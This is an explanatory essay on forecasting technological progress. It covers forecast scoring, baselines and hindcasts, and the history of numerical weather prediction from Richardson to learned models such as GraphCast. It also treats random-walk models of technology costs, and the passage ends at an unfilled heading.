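# Bottlenecks in forecasting technological progress: measurement, theory and computing power

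## What is a technology forecast, and what can make it wrong?

Technology forecasters try to predict when machines, materials and techniques will be invented, how well they will perform, what they will cost and how fast people will adopt them. Forecasting grew into a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts the methods into four families: collecting expert judgement, extending past trends, building models, and working through scenarios or simulations. Trend forecasts are the easiest to check, because anyone can rerun them on old data.

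A checkable forecast gives a quantity and a date, and preferably a probability. For example, *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a roughly 5% chance that solar modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. "Solar power will get cheaper" leaves out how much and by when. A single price for 2030 would include both but not show how far off it might be, and Farmer and Lafond warn that such point forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large.

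### How to judge a forecast

The National Research Council committee argued that the best measure of a forecast's success is whether it improves people's decisions, since nobody can know its accuracy in advance. That is a reasonable purpose for a forecast, but a planner deciding how far to rely on one will still want to know how well the same method has done before.

A forecaster can test a method without waiting decades by making a hindcast, which means picking a past date, forecasting from only the data before it, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this with cost records for 53 technologies. They fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes before a chosen date, forecast every later year for which they had data, then moved the date and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. Many of the forecasts overlap,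 so one odd year in a technology's record can affect many of them, and they don't count as 6,391 separate tests.

Hindcasts can also use information from the future. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests forecasts that derive cost from cumulative production, and its hindcasts assume that the forecaster already knows how much industry will produce. A real forecaster would have to predict that too. Farmer and Lafond's sample has a milder version of this problem. They started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13, including nuclear electricity, whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to drop.

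One way to check forecasts that come with probabilities is to measure their calibration. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know rather little. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier model of how widely posts spread on Twitter. The model's predictions matched the actual figures almost perfectly on average, but it explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts.

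A scoring rule takes both virtues into account by turning each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. His rule is

penalty = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that battery prices will fall below some target by 2030. If she states 70%, her penalty will be 0.09 or 0.49, and she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and states 90%, she expects 0.25. Honesty is her best policy, and that is what makes the rule "proper". The plain distance between p and y lacks this property: under it she would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.34 for stating 90%.

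For a quantity such as a price, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, which applies Brier's rule to every possible threshold and adds up the results. The choice of rule matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

A forecast's score means little without a comparison, usually with a naive baseline, which is a forecast that takes no insight to make. In *Paradigm shifts in forecasting* (2014), the writer Vipul Naik distinguishes persistence of levels, which predicts that tomorrow will equal today, from persistence of trends, which predicts that tomorrow's change will equal today's. Weather forecasters also use climatology, the average for the same date in past years. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, measures skill against climatology, and for one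 measure of pressure patterns in the middle atmosphere, its forecasts beat climatology up to about 22 days ahead.

A forecast has to be compared with a baseline that is hard to beat. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. At that rate, a "no change" forecast is nearly three times too high after ten years, so beating it proves very little. The forecast to beat is one that continues the trend. Martin and colleagues found the same problem with weak baselines in research on social media, where one team reported predicting viral posts "with high accuracy" on a task where a naive baseline also did extremely well.

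### Three constraints and a fourth possibility

Naik studied forecasting in many fields in 2014 in connection with work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, whose forecasters he thought could learn from other fields. (The institute did not formally vet his essays.) In *Lessons from weather forecasting and its history for forecasting as a domain* he divided the meteorologists' problem into three challenges:

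- **Theory:** finding equations that describe how the atmosphere changes from a given starting state.
- **Measurement:** taking enough observations, at enough places and times, to describe that starting state.
- **Computation:** working through the equations before the weather arrives.

He judged computation to have been the critical constraint for weather. The same division into measurement, theory and computation applies to technology, though the critical constraint may be different. Measurement means knowing a technology's present cost or performance and its past record, in units that keep their meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour is the same in any year, but a television set from 1960 is hardly the same product as one from 2010. Theory means knowing what makes the technology improve, and computation means having enough computing power to do the calculation the theory requires.

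The scheme is an old one. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things, and was vast enough to analyse them. For that intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) opens with this passage but does not go as far. It splits prediction error into measurement error, model error and a random remainder that no research can remove. Its formula has no separate term for computing. If someone knows the right equations but can compute only a crude approximation of them, the resulting error would presumably count as model error, which is one reason the theory and computation constraints are hard to tell apart in practice.

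The fourth possibility is irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains because the outcome is partly random. Martin and colleagues illustrate it by contrasting a comet with a die. Better data and models can narrow down the date of the comet's return, but even a perfect model of the die gives only odds. It is hard to tell which one a given technology resembles. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) treats estimates of the limit of predictability as a useful benchmark, because researchers can use them to judge how much their methods could still improve. Yan and Rahal object that nobody can know how much uncertainty is irreducible while other errors remain, because what looks random with today's data may be predictable with better data. On their view, any estimated limit holds only for a particular set of information.

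### How errors grow with the horizon

A toy forecast shows why it matters which constraint is at fault. Suppose a device costs $100 today and its cost will in fact fall by 10% every year. One forecaster gets the starting value wrong and believes that it costs $110. Another gets the slope wrong and expects a fall of 8% a year. The last has the right price and the right current slope but the wrong curve: he expects the yearly fall to shrink by about half a percentage point each year, until it has almost vanished after two decades. All of them forecast too high a cost, by these amounts:

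| Mistake | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong starting value | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong slope | 2% | 12% | 25% | 55% |
| Wrong curve | 0.3% | 6% | 28% | 172% |

In logarithms the pattern is simple. At horizon h the error is

a + bh + ½ch²

where a is the error in the starting value, b the error in the slope and c the error in how fast the slope changes. The first term stays constant, the second grows in proportion to the horizon and the third grows with its square.

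Actual costs also vary unpredictably from year to year. Farmer and Lafond model these changes as random shocks that accumulate, so some error remains even when the forecaster has estimated the trend perfectly. In their simplest version, where the shocks are independent, the typical size of this remaining error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles when the horizon is four times as long.

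Each row of the table corresponds only loosely to a constraint. A wrong starting value is a failure of measurement, but a wrong slope can come from a short and noisy record as well as from ignorance of what drives the trend. The error in the first row stays at 10% only in some kinds of system. In the atmosphere, small errors in the starting state grow into large ones within days, so better measurement of the present can help a weather forecaster much more than someone extending a cost trend.

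### Testing for the bottleneck

The bottleneck is the constraint whose removal would reduce forecast error most. Researchers can find it by relaxing one constraint at a time, holding the others fixed, and measuring how far the error falls.

Suppose a forecaster makes all three mistakes in the table. One year ahead, her forecast is 13% too high. Correcting the starting value reduces the error to 2.5%, while correcting the curve barely helps. Twenty years ahead, her forecast is 4.6 times the true cost. Correcting the starting value reduces that only to 4.2 times, while correcting the curve reduces it to 1.7 times. Her bottleneck is the starting value at short range and the curve at long range, so we can't identify what limits a forecast without knowing its horizon.

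The test needs many forecasts because the errors in a single forecast can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster starts with a cost estimate that is 10% too high and expects costs to fall by 12% a year, when they actually fall by 10%. After five years, her forecast will be less than 2% off. If she corrects only her starting value, it will be about 11% off. Better measurement makes this forecast worse, though it should improve forecasts on average.

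Meteorologists have run something close to the real test. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) compared the centre's regular forecasts, in which everything improved over the years, with a series in which only the number of observations increased. The extra observations contributed less than improvements to the forecasting model did. But every forecast in that series dates from the satellite era, so the comparison measures the value of more data to a centre that already had plenty, not the value of the first weather stations.

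Holding the other constraints fixed is also difficult. Naik noted that gains from computing and from theory in weather forecasting are "not cleanly separable". Faster machines let researchers test and compare more algorithms, so a single increase in computing power can lead to lasting improvements in methods.

### Two roles of computing power

Computing power can help someone make a forecast, and it can also drive the technology being forecast. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied both roles in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In weather prediction, where the computer is the forecaster's tool, ten times as much computing improved three-day forecasts by about a third of a degree. In chess, where the computer is part of the technology that improves, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the rating system of competitive chess.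 Someone who expects chess programs to use a thousand times more computing can calculate the predicted gain, about 726 points, by hand.

Thompson and colleagues attribute between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance across five fields to computing power, with chess at 88%. These figures are based on correlations between computing power and performance, which both rose over several decades, so some of the improvement attributed to computing may be the work of programmers. The same paper cites a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world-champion level on a single ordinary computer of 1994.

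The distinction matters for AI, where "computing power is the bottleneck" usually means that developers cannot get enough chips. A chip shortage may slow AI progress without making it harder to predict, and a bigger computer would not help the forecaster. She needs an estimate of how much computing power developers will buy and a reliable account of how it will affect their systems, which are problems of measurement and theory.

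### When a complicated method overtakes a simple one

Elaborate models can be worth the effort even when simple trends make respectable forecasts. The organisers of the Makridakis Competitions, a series of contests between forecasting methods, concluded that sophisticated methods do not necessarily beat simple ones. Naik accepted this result but thought it mattered less than it seemed to. The best method varied with the horizon, the type of data and the measure of accuracy, and a well-chosen complicated method with enough data and computing power could beat simple ones consistently. Even a modest advantage is useful to an electricity company that must match supply to demand.

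His larger point is that a complicated method can begin well behind a simple one, look useless, and then overtake it and pull away quickly. This can happen when more data become available, from new instruments or a longer record, or when computing becomes cheaper, which let meteorologists divide the atmosphere into finer grids. People may also improve the method itself through many small corrections, with data and computing unchanged. A hindcast tests a complicated method under present conditions, so a poor result does not rule out a good one later.

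Some elaborate forecasting methods are wrong, and more data or computing power will not fix them. Naik asked how to judge a method that supposedly needs only more data or faster machines, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. His main example of a complicated method that succeeded was weather forecasting. It had an unusual advantage while it was still failing, because its equations came from physics that scientists already trusted for other reasons.

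## What did weather forecasting need most: data, theory or computers?

Meteorologists have worked on data, theory and computing power for more than a century, and they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. The constraint that held them back changed several times, and progress on one often depended on progress on another.

### Richardson's forecast

Early forecasters plotted observations on a map and extrapolated using experience and rules of thumb. Staff at Britain's Meteorological Office also kept an index of old weather maps so they could look up days resembling the present one and see what weather had followed.

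The physics that would replace these methods already existed. *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007) traces the idea of using it to the American meteorologist Cleveland Abbe, who recognised by about 1890 that forecasting was a problem in the physics of fluids and heat. In 1904 the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed working out the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then calculating how it would change. He listed seven quantities to follow (pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind) and seven equations for them. He should have replaced one of the equations with one for the conservation of water, but his larger problem was that he had no practical way to solve the equations.

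The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to solve the equations for the atmosphere with arithmetic. He laid a grid over central Europe, replaced the smooth changes in the equations with differences between neighbouring points, and worked out by hand how pressure and wind would change over six hours. He calculated that the pressure at one point would rise by 145 hPa, and published the result in 1922. Pressure at sea level is normally about 1,013 hPa, and the barometer had hardly moved that day.

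Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer with Richardson's grid and starting data, and got 145 hPa again. The error came from the starting data. Pressure and wind are closely balanced in the real atmosphere, but they were not in Richardson's figures, and the imbalance set off large, fast waves, called gravity waves, in the calculation. When Lynch filtered the starting data to restore the balance before running the calculation, the same method gave a change of −0.9 hPa.

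Richardson had enough data for a sensible answer, as Lynch's work with the same observations showed, but he did not know how to prepare them. Earlier work could have warned him. Lynch (2004) points out in *Richardson's Forecast* that the meteorologist Max Margules had shown in 1904 that any attempt to predict pressure from the conservation of air mass would fail. The change in pressure is a small difference between large flows of air in and out, so slight errors in the wind swamp it.

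Even a correct method would have been far too slow without computers. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 204,800 people to work through the earliest numerical weather models by hand.

### The first computer forecasts

By the 1940s, weather services were sending up balloons with radio instruments to measure the upper air. Mathematicians had also discovered that in some calculations on a grid, errors grow out of control unless the time step is short enough for the grid spacing. John von Neumann, who was building an electronic computer in Princeton, picked weather forecasting as an ideal problem for it and started a meteorology project in 1946.

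His team faced two difficulties with the full equations. Gravity waves travel so fast that the calculation would have needed very short time steps, which might have been too much for the planned machine. The team also could not accurately calculate from observations how strongly the air was converging or spreading out, which they needed to know to predict pressure.

The meteorologist Jule Charney got round both problems by simplifying the equations until they no longer allowed gravity waves. In the simplest version, a single equation remains:

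d(ζ + f)/dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. Their sum stays constant as a parcel of air moves, so ζ falls when air drifts north, where f is larger. In 1950 Charney's team used this equation to make four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, the only computer then available. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather, and the results reasonably resembled the real large-scale flow. Better theory had reduced the need for both computing power and data.

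A group in Stockholm began using the method for real forecasts in 1954, on a computer with memory for only 512 numbers. Bengtsson (1999), in *From short-range barotropic modelling to extended-range global weather prediction*, gives results for 36 of its forecasts from late 1955. The correlation between forecast and outcome averaged 0.85 one day ahead and 0.62 three days ahead, but the lowest three-day correlation was 0.02. The errors had several causes: faulty observations, the edges of a map that covered only part of the hemisphere, details too small for the grid, and a model that left out the processes by which storms draw energy from temperature contrasts.

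### Learning to use satellites

In 1979 meteorologists set up the first observing system to cover the whole globe, which combined ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ocean buoys and satellites. But until the mid-1990s, satellite data in the form forecasters then used had at best a neutral effect on forecasts at most centres, according to ECMWF's history of its own work.

A satellite measures radiation rising from a deep layer of air rather than temperature itself, and many different temperature profiles could produce the same reading. At first, forecasters converted the readings into temperatures, using average past conditions to fill in what the satellite could not distinguish. Errors in those averages carried over into the forecast.

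The solution was a better form of data assimilation, the process of turning scattered observations into a complete starting state. ECMWF adopted its present method, four-dimensional variational assimilation or 4D-Var, in 1997. It works roughly like this:

1. Take the latest short forecast as a first guess. It covers the whole globe, including places with no instruments.
2. Run the model forward from this guess through a window of 12 hours (originally six), and calculate what each instrument would have read at its own time and place if the guess were right. For a satellite, this means calculating the radiation itself.
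3. Compare the calculated readings with the real ones.
4. Adjust the state at the start of the window to reduce a penalty. The penalty grows with the misfit to the observations and with the distance from the first guess, and whichever is usually more accurate gets more weight.
5. Repeat until the penalty stops falling, and start the new forecast from the corrected state. That forecast supplies the next first guess.

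A single temperature shows how the weighting works. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10°C, with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1°C. The penalty for a temperature x is

(x − 10)²/2² + (x − 13)²/1²

which is smallest at 12.4°C. The thermometer gets four times the weight of the guess because its typical error is half as large. ECMWF solves a problem of this kind with around ten million observations a day.

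*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) credits variational methods with a breakthrough in the use of satellite data. The southern hemisphere is mostly ocean and has few ground instruments, but after 1999 forecasts for it became almost as good as those for the northern hemisphere. Satellites had supplied data for two decades before forecasters could make full use of it.

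Gaps in the data still matter. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 and trace much of its error to a patch of the tropical East Pacific with hardly any wind observations. When forecasters reran the forecast and kept that patch close to the real weather, the error over Europe fell by about half. They corrected the patch throughout the forecast, not just at the start, so the experiment may also have removed some model error.

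Since no starting state is perfect, forecasters also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, usually with small changes to the model's physics as well. If 35 out of 50 runs bring rain to a town, the chance of rain is about 70%, provided the ensemble is well calibrated. Running many forecasts leaves less computing power for each, so they have to be less detailed. In 2015 ECMWF ran a single forecast on a 16 km grid but used grids of 30 to 60 km for its 50-member ensemble.

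### Where the improvement came from

Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade. By 2015, a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Bengtsson thought in 1999 that progress was slowing and that forecasters were approaching the limit of what anyone could predict. But Bauer and colleagues found steady gains up to 2015, and ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022) still gives a rate of about a day per decade.

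To find out how much of this came from better observations, meteorologists can rerun old forecasts with a newer model. Several centres have produced reanalyses, in which they feed decades of old observations through one fixed forecasting system. Bengtsson reports the results for five-day northern hemisphere forecasts by NCEP, the US forecasting centre. The scores are correlations between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions, and forecasters usually count anything above 0.6 as useful.

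| Year of observations | With that year's model | With the 1995 model |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1980 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1990 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The models of 1972 could not produce a useful five-day forecast, even though that year's observations were good enough for one. Replacing the model adds 0.25 to the score, and then replacing the observations with those of 1990 adds another 0.10. The split might differ if the observations were replaced first, since a 1972 model could have gained more or less from the better data. ECMWF's reanalysis also suggests that better models mattered more than better observations. From 1979 to 1993, ECMWF's real forecasts gained about a day of range, while those from the fixed system gained nothing.

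These experiments show that forecasters needed better models more than better observations. But the 1995 model had better physics and assimilation than its predecessors and also ran on a faster computer, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of theory from those of computing.

#### What computing buys

Halving a weather model's grid spacing in all three dimensions takes 16 (2⁴) times as much computing, because there are eight times as many boxes and the time step must be half as long to keep the calculation stable. ECMWF refined its horizontal grid from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If it had refined the vertical grid and the time step in proportion, it would have needed about 300,000 times as much computing.

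Thompson and colleagues found that the US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts were a third of a degree Fahrenheit more accurate for every tenfold increase in computing power. Halving the grid spacing requires a 16-fold increase, which at that rate corresponds to an improvement of about 0.4°F. The service's computing power grew by about 50% a year, enough to halve the spacing roughly every seven years, and the three-day error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

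In their figures, computing power accounts for 94% of the variation in the error of three-day forecasts and 73% for seven-day forecasts. The three-day figure is the highest in their five fields, which range from 49% to 94%. But these are correlations, and computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Almost anything else that improved steadily over the period, such as satellites or assimilation methods, would therefore match the fall in error about as well.

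Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power caused forecasts to improve. They rely more on experiments than on the statistics to establish this. A weather service can test whether twice the computing would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They add that agencies would hardly have spent so much on computers that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that computing improves forecasts, but they don't show that it produced 94% of the improvement.

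The figure also includes gains from better algorithms, such as 4D-Var. In its original form, 4D-Var needed too much computation even for faster machines, and ECMWF could use it only after researchers found a way to do most of the computation with a simplified model on a coarser grid. A regression on computing power would attribute the whole gain to the machines.

*Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros 2012) gives another estimate, based on German records. The error of one-day forecasts halved about every ten years, and the error of seven-day forecasts about every 40 years. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as Gros assumes, then halving the error took about 100 times as much computing for a one-day forecast and about 100 million times as much for a seven-day one. Both figures are calculated as if computing caused the whole improvement, so its actual return was presumably even lower.

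#### Two findings that seem to disagree

Källén and Magnusson seem to disagree. They found that a better model helped ECMWF more than extra observations did, and that better starting states contributed a lot around the year 2000. They do not list computing among the sources of improvement.

Both findings can be true, because Källén and Magnusson count finer resolution as an improvement to the model, and finer resolution was one of the main things forecasters used faster computers for. The improvement in starting states also came soon after the introduction of 4D-Var, which needed a great deal of computing. Källén and Magnusson sort the gains by which part of the forecasting system improved, while Thompson and colleagues look at computing power, one of the resources that went into the system.

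The contributions also interact. A more accurate model produces a better first guess, which helps forecasters extract more from the observations and so improves the forecast. For this reason, Bauer and colleagues consider the contributions difficult to separate. Sometimes one improvement hides another. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2002), in *Some Aspects of the Improvement in Skill of Numerical Weather Prediction*, describe a period when the forecasting model was improving but also amplified errors in the starting state more strongly. Forecasts beyond a few days improved less than people had expected from the progress at short range.

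Experts disagree about which constraint mattered most. Naik chose computation, while Bengtsson put scientific understanding first and called powerful computers necessary but not sufficient. The Stockholm computer of 1954 would have needed six to eight years for the calculations that ECMWF did in a day in 1998. But Charney's single equation left out the energy that storms draw from temperature contrasts, and running it on a 1998 computer would not have fixed that.

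Over the whole century, weather forecasting seems to have needed computing power most. Abbe and Bjerknes had set out most of the equations by 1904, but forecasters could not solve the full set until supercomputers became available in the 1970s. They spent part of those 70 years finding simpler equations that their machines could handle.

### Models that learn from past weather

In 2014 Naik guessed that machine learning would be most useful for replacing the adjustments that human forecasters make to a model's output, rather than for the core simulation. He called this uninformed speculation, and it turned out to be wrong, because neural networks can now do the simulation themselves.

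GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours from now from its state now and six hours ago. It then uses its output as input, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. Instead of giving it the equations of motion, its developers trained it on the weather of 1979 to 2015, as recorded in ECMWF's reanalysis ERA5, by adjusting its parameters until its predictions came close to what happened next.

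Learned weather models need little computing power to run, partly because they take long time steps. ECMWF's physics-based model of 2015 needed 1,440 ten-minute steps for a ten-day forecast. Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, can cover the same period in ten one-day steps.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that learned models now rival physics-based ones at ranges from a few hours to about a month, while using a fraction of the computing power, and that they can produce well-calibrated ensembles. ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 2025.

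Physics-based models remain essential in 2026. Learned models generally start from a state that a physics-based system has assembled by data assimilation, and they are trained on reanalyses produced by such systems. Some newer systems forecast directly from observations, but even they use observational products that rely on physical modelling. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based models deteriorated, the data and starting states for learned models would too.

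Learned models can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from the training data. Many also produce blurred forecasts, because the usual training penalty counts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place as two errors, one where the storm should have been and one where it was forecast. A blurred storm spread over both places gets a smaller penalty.

The computing power needed to run a forecast is now much less of a constraint than it was. But the new models depend on a long, uniform record of the whole atmosphere. Meteorologists had such a record only because physics-based models had already turned decades of patchy observations into complete maps.

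### Chaos and the two-week limit

The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning two nearly identical states drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. If small errors double every five days, halving the error in the starting state extends the forecast by five days, and cutting it to a tenth extends the forecast by about 17. If errors always doubled at this rate, accurate enough measurements would allow forecasts for any date.

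The mathematician and meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that more accurate measurements could not extend forecasts indefinitely, because errors in the smallest features of the weather grow fastest. For example, if halving the error once extended forecasts by four days, halving it again by two, then by one, and so on, the total gain would never exceed eight days.

The usual figure for the limit on useful weather forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and others, although people often attribute it to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early model and extrapolated the limit from that rate. More realistic models have given similar or slightly higher figures. In one study, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth extended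 useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other studies compared nearly identical runs of a single model and found limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

The limit also depends on the type of weather being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, and about a month for large-scale patterns.

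### A better start or a better model?

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast much further ahead. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work backwards from an error in its forecast and calculate which small changes to the starting state would have reduced it. They began with the ERA5 state, made a forecast, compared it with what had happened, adjusted the starting state and repeated this many times. They first matched two days of weather, then lengthened the period in steps to 14 days.

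They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year not in GraphCast's training data. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in a starting state, but cut the squared error of the ten-day forecast by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. Without squaring, the error fell by about 63%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting state to match 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days on average.

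These hindcasts are unusual because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting state. Their result suggests that such states exist, at least for GraphCast. It provides no way to find one before the weather happens, and it does not extend the range of real forecasts.

A starting state that makes GraphCast more accurate may not be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, because it may instead compensate for errors in the model. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its squared error fell most in forecasts four days ahead, by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Their earlier test on a single heatwave had made model error seem unimportant because both models improved by similar amounts, but the larger sample contradicted this.

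Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather received only part of each adjustment. It takes in data from one moment, while GraphCast uses two, and it lacks some of GraphCast's variables.

In November 2026 they tried to separate the two kinds of error directly. For *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) they took 36 starting times from 2017 and corrected the starting state, the model or both. To correct the model they left its original parameters alone and fitted a small adjustment to them, separately for each starting time. The average reductions in GraphCast's error over ten days were almost the same:

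| What they corrected | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |

They also varied the balance between the two corrections, from nearly all model to nearly all starting state, and the forecasts were about equally good throughout. This makes it hard to find a bottleneck by removing one error at a time. If correcting either the starting state or the model can remove most of the error, the size of the improvement does not show which one caused the error.

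Next they used Pangu-Weather as a check. The computer could change the starting state only if the change improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. If it helped only GraphCast, the computer corrected GraphCast instead. They reasoned that a change that helps two different models is more likely to correct an error in the estimate of the atmosphere.

Without the referee, the new starting states cut GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, they cut the errors by 31% and 21%, which greatly narrowed the gap between the models. GraphCast still kept most of its improvement, because the starting state and model corrections together cut its error by 75%.

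Checking against a second model cannot reveal a fault that both models share. The corrections to the starting state and to the model were also not fully separate. Without its matching starting state, the model correction improved GraphCast's forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse by the fifth. Vonich and Hakim suspect that the correction may partly fit the particular weather of those ten days.

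When the researchers allowed a new model correction for every day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%, but the extra freedom made the risk of overfitting to that particular weather even greater. They cannot separate genuine correction from overfitting, so they are now less sure that their earlier forecasts of about 30 days are evidence of a longer natural limit to forecasting.

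## How accurately can a technology's past trend predict its future cost?

People who forecast technology costs mostly extend the past trend, because nobody has equations for the price of a solar panel comparable to the trusted physics that meteorologists could start from. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors in such forecasts should be, then tested the result against the cost records of 53 technologies.

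### A random walk with drift

Their model is a noisy version of Moore's law. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost after inflation. Each year

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock from a bell curve with mean zero. The typical size of the shocks, their standard deviation K, is the volatility. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

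In the random walk model, a shock is permanent. If a shortage pushes the price up by 20%, next year's change starts from the higher price, and nothing pulls it back to the old path. The traditional method assumes that the price will return to that path. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extended it to forecast future costs. Solar prices had recently risen above the line, so the paper's forecast for solar electricity begins with a sudden drop in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

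A forecast with the random walk takes three steps:

1. Collect the costs for the last m + 1 years, which give m yearly changes.
2. Average the changes to estimate the drift, and measure their spread to estimate the volatility.
3. Start from the latest cost and add the drift once for each of the τ years ahead.

The drift in step 2 is the difference between the newest and oldest values of y, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out when the yearly changes are added up. The latest cost therefore enters the forecast twice, as the starting point and as one end of the slope. If a measurement error makes that cost 10% too high, the forecast for ten years ahead will be 33% too high with m = 5 and 13% too high with m = 33.

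### How fast the errors should grow

If the model is right, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks that will arrive between now and the target date, each of which adds the same amount to the expected squared error. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. This error throws the forecast further off each year, so its square grows with τ², but a longer record reduces it. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With five yearly changes and a 20-year horizon, error in the drift accounts for four-fifths of the total.

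She does not know K either, and has to estimate it from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the estimated volatility, which also let them put milk and transistors on the same graph. The expected square of this normalised error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For m = 5 the extra factor is 2, and for m = 33 it is close to 1.

The formula assumes that one year's shock tells us nothing about the next. In the cost records, though, a year of unusually fast improvement tends to precede another. One likely cause is that the yearly figures are averages over the year, which can create such a link even when the underlying price has none. Farmer and Lafond allowed for it by letting a fraction θ of each shock recur in the following year. The expected squared error, with K known, becomes

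K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They chose θ = 0.63. At long horizons this nearly doubles the squared error, which makes the typical error about 38% larger. The point forecast stays the same. They also tried using the link to adjust the point forecasts, but this improved them by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

### What the hindcasts found

Errors in the 6,391 hindcasts grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well from three to 20 years. At one and two years the actual errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but within the range expected from chance. With θ = 0, the predicted squared errors were about half the actual ones. The distribution of the normalised errors also had roughly the predicted shape, with no sign that extreme errors were much more common than the model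 predicts.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than their past trends implied.

They also tested whether old data help, since a forecaster should ignore the distant past if a technology's drift keeps changing. Errors kept shrinking as they raised m from 4 to 16, about as fast as expected if the drift were constant. Beyond 16, fewer than a third of the records were long enough to use.

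A smaller test produced similar results. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, one team fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range. The test covered only four years, and a forecaster can also pass it by making the range too wide.

### Fast technologies are harder to pin down

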